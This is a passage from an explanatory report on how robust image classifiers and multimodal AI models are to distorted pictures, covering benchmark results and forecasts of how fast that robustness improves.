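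The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a more negative score means a harder distortion. The researchers then compared people and models at similar levels of difficulty, excluding distortions so strong that people were only guessing. People's mistakes agreed with each other far more than with any model's. This is better evidence for a difference in strategy than the LAION-C figures, though it comes from older distortions.

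Some of the multimodal models' errors on LAION-C show the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled a mildly distorted mosaic of a fish as a dog and described the dog's head and front legs. When GPT-4o and Gemini failed on Stickers, they usually named something in one of the pasted pieces.

### Fine-tuning on the new distortions

A model might fail on LAION-C because the distortions leave nothing to recognize. To check this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion captioned web images and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's distortions applied.

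| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from about 57% to 88% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.6 points. Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. On the strongest version of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The strongest versions of Mosaic and Stickers may remove too much information, since the fine-tuned model still got fewer than half of those pictures right.

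The experiment doesn't prove that a model could reach these scores without training on the distortions, or that the object remains recognizable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may rely on the background or other cues that people wouldn't use. They describe its scores as an upper bound for ordinary models, which isn't strictly true, because another transformer scored 98.6% on the checkerboard without such training.

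The fine-tuning shows that models have room to improve. EVA-G is 20 points below the fine-tuned model, and most other models are much further behind. Training on LAION-C would close the gap in scores but invalidate the test, so Li and colleagues ask developers not to do it.

### Multimodal models on altered pictures

Many people now use a general multimodal model where they would once have used a classifier. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from four families with public weights. It altered the pictures in 49 ways. Of these, 42 came at three strengths and seven, such as mirroring, were either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The main results are for nine models that answered without reasoning first.

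The models answered multiple-choice questions from two existing tests. MMBench has fairly simple questions about what a picture shows, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with diagrams and other images. Without the pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, where models can often guess the answer from the text.

The most harmful changes altered the layout of a picture's details:

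| Change to the picture | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Turning it upside down | 10.3 points |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 points |
| Slight frosted-glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Mirroring it left to right | 6.9 points |
| Severe darkening | 1.6 points |

Two other changes lowered scores even more. At full strength, elastic distortion took at least 23 points off every model's score, and enlarging the picture sixfold took off between 26 and 34. Strong JPEG compression, which is common on the web, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than a point. Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that moving small details around disrupts a vision transformer's patches.

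Some of these losses may have causes other than weak recognition. Enlarging a picture removes no information, so a drop of around 30 points in every model probably reflects how the systems resize, divide or crop large pictures. Developers could fix that without making recognition more robust. Mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right, but the recorded answer stays the same, so a correct response can be marked wrong.

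Frosted-glass blur lowered scores most at its lowest strength. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at low strength, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. In the listed settings, only the amount of smoothing increases with strength, so the stronger versions may smooth away the misplaced details that cause errors. This fits the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that removing fine detail improved a ResNet-50's performance on images with this blur.

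Saxena and colleagues also found that size doesn't determine robustness. They calculated each model's mean corruption error on MMBench, where lower is better, using a Gemma 3 model instead of AlexNet as the reference with a score of 100. In the Qwen family, the error fell with size, from 77.5 to 70.8 to 62.9. In the InternVL family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.0. The smallest Qwen model was more robust than any InternVL model, including one more than three times its size.

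The finding is limited because it compares only two or three sizes per family and leaves out the largest models. Within each family, the average loss on MMBench did shrink slightly as size increased. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. The Qwen model with 8 billion parameters lost an average of about 2.5 points when it answered directly and 3.2 when told to think step by step, and a version trained to reason lost 3.0.

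### Robust models and models that ignore the picture

A multimodal model can also look robust because it makes little use of the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore compared each loss with the benefit of having a picture at all:

relative corruption error = 100 × (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without pictures)

The Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean pictures and 42.0% without any, so the pictures added 48.2 points. The sixfold enlargement lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain.

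On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better on altered pictures than on clean ones, so its average relative error was negative. But having pictures raised its score by only 7 points, compared with 17 for the largest Qwen model, which lost more to the alterations. A table of losses alone would make the smallest model look more robust, mostly because pictures added less to its score.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in three small open models. As the researchers increased the blur in the pictures, the models kept giving the same answers to many questions, even when no outlines were visible. Between clean pictures and the strongest blur, average accuracy fell by 28 points for one model and only 12 for another, but the smaller drop may just mean that the second model was less sensitive to the pictures.

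This makes it harder to interpret the small losses of the newest commercial models. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to pictures that accompanied questions about space and physics:

| Model | Clean pictures | Strongest noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% | 0.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% | 6.1 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% | 2.4 points |
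| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 47.1% | 2.6 points |

No model in the comparison lost more than about 6 points, far less than the networks of 2018 lost. But the models also got many questions wrong with clean images, and some questions may not depend on details that noise can hide. The loss would be easier to interpret if the models had also been scored on the same questions without the pictures.

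Results also vary with the questions. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models on corrupted pictures from science exams, found two open models the most consistently robust, ahead of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions with clean pictures, which is worse than random guessing. That score probably reflects the format of the answers more than the model's ability to recognize images, which is a reason for caution about the paper's other results.

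### Driving in real rain, snow and fog

Researchers now also test multimodal models on natural shifts. *OODBench* (2026), for example, uses common categories that remain hard to recognize in varied real pictures, and reports important weaknesses. A more practical test uses recordings made on roads.

For *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 572 driving videos filmed at night or in rain, snow or fog, and wrote three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty for each. A basic question might be whether the car stopped for a red light, and a hard one how many vehicles were waiting on the left at the start. The table shows some of the results from November 2026.

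| Model | Basic questions | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2% | 89.9% | 83.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2% | 89.0% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.7% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.5% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 81.5% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 78.6% |

Even the best model got about one in ten basic questions wrong. These questions matter most for safety, according to ratings that He and colleagues obtained from Claude Opus 5.5. A model with a higher overall score can still do worse on them. Kimi K3, for example, beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but scored nearly 3 points lower on the basic questions.

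The weather didn't cause all of these mistakes. The real videos have no clear-weather versions, so nobody can tell how many questions a model would have missed anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in fog (94.0%) than in rain (86.3%), probably because the foggy videos had easier scenes or questions.

To measure the loss directly, He and colleagues added twelve kinds of damage to 10,841 clean samples of driving and everyday life. All 23 open models they tested lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy. Size helped somewhat. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model lost 10.4 points and the largest lost 7.9, but the second smallest lost 11.3.

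Newer models were not consistently better. The 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 scored 80.3%, 80.3% and 76.0% on the damaged videos, and 82.2%, 80.8% and 81.2% on the real bad-weather videos. The score of Qwen3.8, the newest of the three, also dropped the most when damage was added. This is only one family, and its developers may have been aiming at other skills.

### Synthetic damage as a guide to real conditions

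He and colleagues found that tests with simulated weather can give the wrong ranking of models. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 by 3 to 7 points in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, but trailed it by 5 to 7 points in the real versions of all four conditions. The real and simulated videos also differ in their scenes and questions, so the weather may not have caused the reversal.

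*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025 for models that label every pixel in a picture, reporting that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real distribution shifts. This conflicts less with He and colleagues' result than it appears to. Of the 23 open models they ran on both synthetic and real videos, the same four did best on both. Synthetic tests seem good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two models of similar quality.

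Training on synthetic damage also helped in real weather. After He and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on their synthetic videos, its accuracy on the real ones rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. A model three times its size scored slightly higher without this training.

More training of the same kind could undo the gain. Two versions of the model differed only in their learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. They scored almost the same on held-out synthetic videos, 87.4% and 87.3%, so a developer could not have used those scores to tell which would do better on real videos. On real videos, the first scored 75.0%, below where it had started, and the second scored 81.8%.

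### Asking a model how much it will lose

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models can predict how much worse they will do on degraded pictures, which would help someone who wants to use a model with a poor camera. They asked 27 open and six commercial models to predict their accuracy on pictures with lower resolution, blur, compression, noise or hidden parts, and then measured their actual accuracy.

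Nearly all of the open models predicted that blur and hidden parts would lower accuracy, but most expected far too large a drop, often to zero, even though a model that sees nothing can still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was a better prediction than its own. The commercial models predicted better than the open ones but did not beat that average. On four kinds of damage, GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were 2 points less accurate than the average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points less accurate, compared with 15 points for the open models.

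The probability that a model assigns to its own answers was more informative. Kim and Moon found that it tracks the model's own losses at low resolution, and a developer can estimate it from only a few unlabeled pictures of the new setting. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so developers who use them have to collect and label pictures from the actual camera to find out how well the model performs.

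## How fast robustness has improved and whether a young field should expect more

The newer tests are too recent to show a rate of progress. ImageNet-C has dated scores since 2018, so it is still the best record of how quickly classifiers have become robust to corruptions. The rate depends heavily on which models are compared. Comparing scores for the same network measures progress in training methods, while tracking the best model of any kind also includes gains from larger networks and more training images.

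### ResNet-50 since 2019

OpenCodePapers, an archive of machine-learning leaderboards, lists mean corruption errors (mCEs, where lower is better) by the date of each paper. The table combines some of the archive's ResNet-50 scores with others from individual papers.

| Date | Training method | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Standard | 76.7 |
| December 2019 | AugMix | 65.3 |
| June 2020 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 |
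| June 2021 | QualNet | 50.6 |
| December 2021 | DeepAugment and PRIME | 51.3 |
| April 2023 | Robustmix | 61.2 |
| July 2023 | HybridAugment++, DeepAugment and AugMix | 56.1 |
| May 2025 | OPTIMA | 68.4 |

Between March 2019 and December 2021, the mCE fell 25 points, from 76.7 to 51.3, or about 9 points a year. But 23 of those points came in the first 15 months, a rate of 18 points a year. Over the next 18 months, combining DeepAugment with PRIME lowered it by only another 2.3 points, and QualNet had already done slightly better.

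The starting date of March 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. It is the date of the final ImageNet-C paper, but the preprint came out in July 2018, and training on stylized pictures had reached 69.3 by that November. Counting from July 2018 lowers the average to about 7 points a year.

The later methods in the table did not beat the 2021 scores. *Robustmix* (2023) blends pictures one frequency band at a time. *HybridAugment++* (2023) mixes the fine detail of different pictures and scored 67.3 without the two older methods. OPTIMA, from *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), uses Bayesian statistics to tune an existing augmentation.

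The leaderboard also lists a ResNet-50 score of 49.95 from August 2024, but this is the plain average error that Bennabhaktula and colleagues reported, not an mCE in the usual sense. It therefore isn't evidence that progress continued at half a point a year. Modas and colleagues had already reached an average error of 40.1% with DeepAugment and PRIME in 2021.

Wang and colleagues list a score of 47.9, lower than any in the table, for RoHL, a 2021 method that smooths the responses of a network's first layer. They collected their scores from many papers, and some conflict with other sources. For example, they give an mCE of 58.1 for a network with blur filters, while *Robustmix* and *HybridAugment++* both give 73.4. If 47.9 is right, progress up to 2021 was a little faster than the table suggests, and scores since then look just as flat.

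Training methods may have kept improving during the flat years. Many later papers test a new method by itself instead of adding it to the strongest existing combination. ResNet-50 may also be too small to benefit much more. DeepAugment and AugMix together brought ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many weights, down to 44.5.

### The best model of any kind

The best mCE on the leaderboard fell from 69.3 in November 2018 to 28.2 for DINOv2 in April 2023, or about 9 points a year. This average is misleading because the leaderboard omits two important scores from 2019: the 62.2 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for ResNeXt-101 in March, and the 31.2 that Noisy Student reached in November.

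With these two scores included, the best mCE fell by 31 points in less than eight months of 2019, then by only 3 points in the next three and a half years. If we use Noisy Student's revised score of 28.3 instead, DINOv2 improved on it by only 0.1 points.

The record began to improve again in August 2025, when Siméoni and colleagues reported a score of 19.6 for DINOv3. However, they also retested DINOv2 and got 24.1, and using that score removes almost half of DINOv3's apparent gain over the older model.

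| Period and scores | Start | End | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to April 2023, leaderboard only | 69.3 | 28.2 | 9.4 |
| November 2019 to April 2023, with Noisy Student | 31.2 | 28.2 | 0.9 |
| April 2023 to August 2025, scores as first reported | 28.2 | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| April 2023 to August 2025, DINOv2 retested | 24.1 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| November 2019 to August 2025, with Noisy Student | 31.2 | 19.6 | 2.0 |

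The fairest summary is that robustness has improved by about 2 points a year since Noisy Student, about a fifth of the rate you would infer from the leaderboard.

### How the scale changes a projection

To extend these trends, a forecaster has to decide what will stay constant. It could be the number of points gained each year, the percentage by which the error shrinks, or the fall in the log-odds of an error. If E is the share of corrupted pictures that a model gets wrong, then

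log-odds = ln(E / (1 − E))

On this scale, cutting the error from 50% to 40% counts as much as cutting it from 10% to 6.9%.

The scale used to measure improvement can change how impressive a result looks. ResNet-50's error on corrupted pictures fell from 61.9% to 40.1% between 2019 and 2021. The error fell from roughly 22% in DINOv2's original score to 15.5% in DINOv3's. The second drop is a third as large as the first in percentage points and half as large in log-odds. As a percentage of the starting error, the two are similar, at 35% for ResNet-50 and 30% for the DINO models.

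The table extends two trends by five years. The first projection starts in December 2021 and uses ResNet-50's average pace since March 2019. The second starts in August 2025 and uses the best models' pace since Noisy Student.

| What stays constant each year | ResNet-50's mCE in December 2026 | Best mCE in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 5 | 9.5 |
| Fall in log-odds | 15 | 12.6 |
| Percentage cut in error | 25 | 13.1 |

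All three projections for ResNet-50 were far too optimistic, because its published scores have stayed around 50. The forecaster's main mistake would have been treating a burst of progress as a steady trend. Choosing the scale more carefully would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

For the best model, the percentage version works like this:

yearly factor = (19.6 / 31.2)^(1/5.75) = 0.922

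mCE in August 2030 = 19.6 × 0.922⁵ = 13.1

The exponent 5.75 is the number of years between the two scores. Here too, the choice of period matters more than the choice of scale. The slow rate of improvement from 2019 to 2023 would give an mCE of about 17, and the rate from 2023 to 2025, using scores as first reported, would give about 9.

The lower half of this range is hard to believe. DINOv3 gets 11.6% of clean pictures wrong. If it made no extra mistakes on corrupted ones, its mCE would still be about 15, so a lower score would require better recognition of clean pictures too. Accuracy on clean pictures has improved very little, from 88.4% for Noisy Student to 89.5% for the best model in the DINOv3 comparison. Some heavily corrupted pictures are also unrecognizable to anyone. An mCE between 15 and 18 in 2030 therefore seems more likely than the 13 that the formula gives.

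### The argument from a young field

Researchers often say that robustness has room to improve, or that the work is recent. Put together, such remarks suggest an argument for expecting large further gains. As a reconstruction, it has four premises:

1. Researchers have worked on robustness for only a few years.
2. They have tried few of the possible methods.
3. The methods they have tried brought large gains.
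4. People recognize many pictures that classifiers get wrong, so much better performance is possible.

In 2020 this was a good argument. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that years of work on network design brought only "minuscule changes" in relative robustness. Once researchers had a benchmark and began to design training methods for it, ResNet-50's mCE fell by 30% in 15 months. This suggests that robustness had improved so little partly because it had received little attention, and that more attention could bring quick results.

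The first two premises have become weaker since then. More than eight years have passed since the ImageNet-C preprint. Wang and colleagues show that interest in the topic rose between 2012 and 2023, and they describe 59 methods. Of these, 34 are forms of data augmentation, 13 change the way a network learns and 12 change its components. They argue that researchers have neglected regularization, which restricts what a network can learn. A defender of the argument could reply that the field has explored data augmentation thoroughly and other directions hardly at all. But researchers may have neglected some directions because they tried them briefly and found them unpromising.

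Human performance also gives less reason than it once did to expect further gains, at least for the best models. In 2018, the preprint *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman" in relative robustness. By 2025, the best models matched people on average on LAION-C, although people still did better on some distortions. Where people do better, their performance shows that improvement is possible, but not how long it will take.

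The third premise is true, but it can support the opposite conclusion. We would see large early gains whether the field had plenty of good ideas left or had used its best ideas first. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how gains usually change as a benchmark gets older.

### Erdil and Sevilla's model of record improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied how the size of an improvement depends on the number of previous records. They began with speedrunning, competing to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records are numerous and well documented. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021.

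Let R(t) be the error rate of the t-th record on a benchmark, as a share between 0 and 1. The model is

ln[L(R(t)) − L(R(t+1))] = α + β × ln(t) + ε

where L is the log-odds and ε is random variation. The term in square brackets is the size of the improvement from one record to the next. Without the random variation, the formula becomes

improvement = e^α × t^β

Erdil and Sevilla estimated α at −1.545 and β at −0.573 from benchmarks with at least four record scores. The typical first improvement is therefore 0.21 in log-odds, the fifth 0.08 and the tenth 0.06. Improvements get smaller, but whether their total has a limit depends on β.

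If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum approaches a limit, and the error rate settles at a floor above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the sum grows without limit and the error rate approaches zero. The estimate of −0.573 is well above −1, so the model has no such floor. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their best possible scores, since improvements would have shrunk faster near a floor. For speedrunning, where players may be closer to the fastest possible times, β was about −0.93.

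In a test that left out each benchmark's last improvement, the model predicted it with an average error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. This is good evidence that diminishing returns are common and that accounting for them helps with forecasting.

The evidence that there is no floor is weaker. A second version of the model, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant factor, predicted almost as well, with an error of 17.3%. Its improvements add up to a limit, so the error rate has a floor. Erdil and Sevilla wrote that their data were too noisy to establish which version was better. Even the longest series had only 13 improvements, and they left out benchmarks with fewer than four record scores, which probably excluded some where progress had stopped early.

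#### Applying the model to ImageNet-C

The model requires error rates between 0 and 1, and an mCE can exceed 100. However, Modas and colleagues also report plain accuracy for ResNet-50, which allows a rough check.

| New record | Error before and after | Improvement in log-odds | Model's typical improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 61.9% to 51.7% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 51.7% to 41.9% | 0.39 | 0.14 |
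| DeepAugment and PRIME | 41.9% to 40.1% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The first two gains were two to three times the typical size, and the third was smaller than typical. Under the model, about 95% of improvements should fall between one-seventh and seven times the typical size, so none of these gains is surprising.

For the same reason, the model gives only a rough prediction of the next record. A typical fourth improvement would lower ResNet-50's error from 40.1% to 37.8%, but the 95% range runs from about 25% to just under 40%. The model of machine-learning benchmarks also counts records and ignores the time between them, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether the next record will take six months or ten years. For ResNet-50, the long wait since 2021 has mattered more than the size of each improvement.

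More recent results on fixed networks are consistent with diminishing returns. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) compares six ways of altering a small ResNet during training. All six raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 32.9% to between 34.9% and 35.6%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on clean pictures. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) raised CLIP's accuracy from 25.7% to 26.3%, compared with 25.8% for an earlier adaptation method. Neither paper combined its method with all the best existing ones, so these small gains are only weak evidence of how much a determined attempt at a record could achieve.

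#### Are robustness tests far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla suspected that most benchmarks have a floor above zero, and that progress would slow as models approached it. ImageNet-C now seems to be near its floor. The best score on the leaderboard was 33.8 when their data ended in November 2021. DINOv3 has since scored 19.6, which is less than 5 points above what it would score if corruption caused it no extra mistakes.

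That conclusion fits harder tests better. The best models still have about 20 points to gain on LAION-C and ObjectNet. On the adversarial CIFAR-10 benchmark, the record is about 15 points below the projected ceiling, but closing that gap with computing power alone would take an infeasible amount of it.

### Gains from general scaling

The youth of robustness research is a reason to expect more gains only if that research produces them. It produced most of the gains for ResNet-50, but the lowest error rates on ImageNet-C came from general-purpose models trained on huge image collections.

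Pretraining on more pictures can make the same network more robust. CAFormer-B36, a network with 99 million weights, has an mCE of 42.6 on the OpenCodePapers leaderboard, or 31.8 with pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. This gain of about 11 points is more than four times what PRIME added to the best earlier combination for ResNet-50.

Making the network larger helps less reliably. Wang and colleagues compared 35 networks trained only on ImageNet and found that mCE fell steadily with size up to about 100 million weights, but very little beyond that. They also tested BiT, a family of ResNets. A small BiT network that had learned from a larger one was more robust than much larger BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned.

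Small models can therefore gain some of the benefits of scale. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes Proteus, which trains a small vision transformer to imitate a larger DINOv2 model. Proteus uses only the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, while DINOv2 was trained on 142 million. The table compares Proteus with DINOv2 models of the same size, which were also trained to imitate a larger one.

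| Size of vision transformer | DINOv2's mCE | Proteus's mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| Base | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| Large | 31.4 | 29.9 |

Proteus was better on corruptions at every size, but about 3 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Its small version scored slightly better than the best ResNet-50 trained with PRIME. So models of a fixed size can keep improving after augmentation stops helping, as long as someone keeps training better large models for them to learn from.

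Higher accuracy on clean pictures does not fully explain these gains. Noisy Student and DINOv3 both score 88.4% on clean ImageNet pictures, but their mCEs are 28.3 and 19.6. Larger test pictures probably explain part of the difference, but a forecast based on clean accuracy alone would have shown no improvement.

Scaling partly overlaps with robustness research. Noisy Student and the DINO models both learn from altered versions of the same picture, an idea close to the one behind AugMix. Still, for the best models, growth in training data and compute is probably a better guide to future robustness gains than the age of the field. A forecaster who expects that growth to slow should expect slower gains in robustness too, even if the field is young.

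### Tests that age

New tests also complicate the argument, because a field can look young for as long as it keeps replacing its old ones. When a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores on the new test can rise quickly because nobody has worked on it before. In Erdil and Sevilla's terms, the count of records t goes back to 1 and the typical improvement goes back to 0.21.

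Early progress on a new test will be partly real improvement and partly developers learning what the test contains. For example, DeepAugment and AugMix together gained only a little more than half as much on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. If the same proportion held for the whole fall in ImageNet-C error from 76.7 to 51.3, the improvement of 9 points a year would shrink to about 5.

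A saturated test can also hide remaining weaknesses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image editing, including JPEG compression and changes to brightness and contrast. They measured how much each edit changed the list of numbers a model produces to describe a picture. The models were generally not robust by this measure, and the edits also made classification based on those numbers less accurate.

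Liu and colleagues also found that their robustness scores could predict the harm to later tasks, and that fine-tuning made the models more robust without making them less useful. This supports the claim that improvement is still possible, even on corruptions that models have encountered many times. But nobody has measured these scores over several years, so they can't show how fast robustness will improve.

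### Whether AI-assisted research could change the rate

Erdil and Sevilla's data end in 2021, so they mostly show how records accumulated when people did the research. If AI systems let researchers test many more ideas, records could come more often. The model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The first five improvements on a benchmark, at their typical sizes, lower the log-odds of an error by 0.65 in total, and the next five lower them by 0.33. A field that made ten improvements in the time it once needed for five would therefore progress about 1.5 times as fast.

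This calculation assumes that AI would find the same kinds of improvement as people, only sooner, but AI might also find better ones. Under the model, about one improvement in fifty is more than seven times the typical size, and a faster search would reach one that large earlier.

Erdil and Sevilla also considered a formula from economics that includes research effort directly:

proportional rate of improvement ∝ S^(−φ) × I^λ

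Here S is the current record, I is the amount of effort, and φ and λ are constants. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of improvement. The formula fitted the speedrunning data poorly, so it is a weak basis for predicting what more effort would do for robustness.

AI-assisted research could help with ResNet-50 by testing the combinations of methods that people have left untried since 2021. For the largest models, each experiment needs a long training run, so more ideas would speed up progress only if developers also had the computing power to test them.
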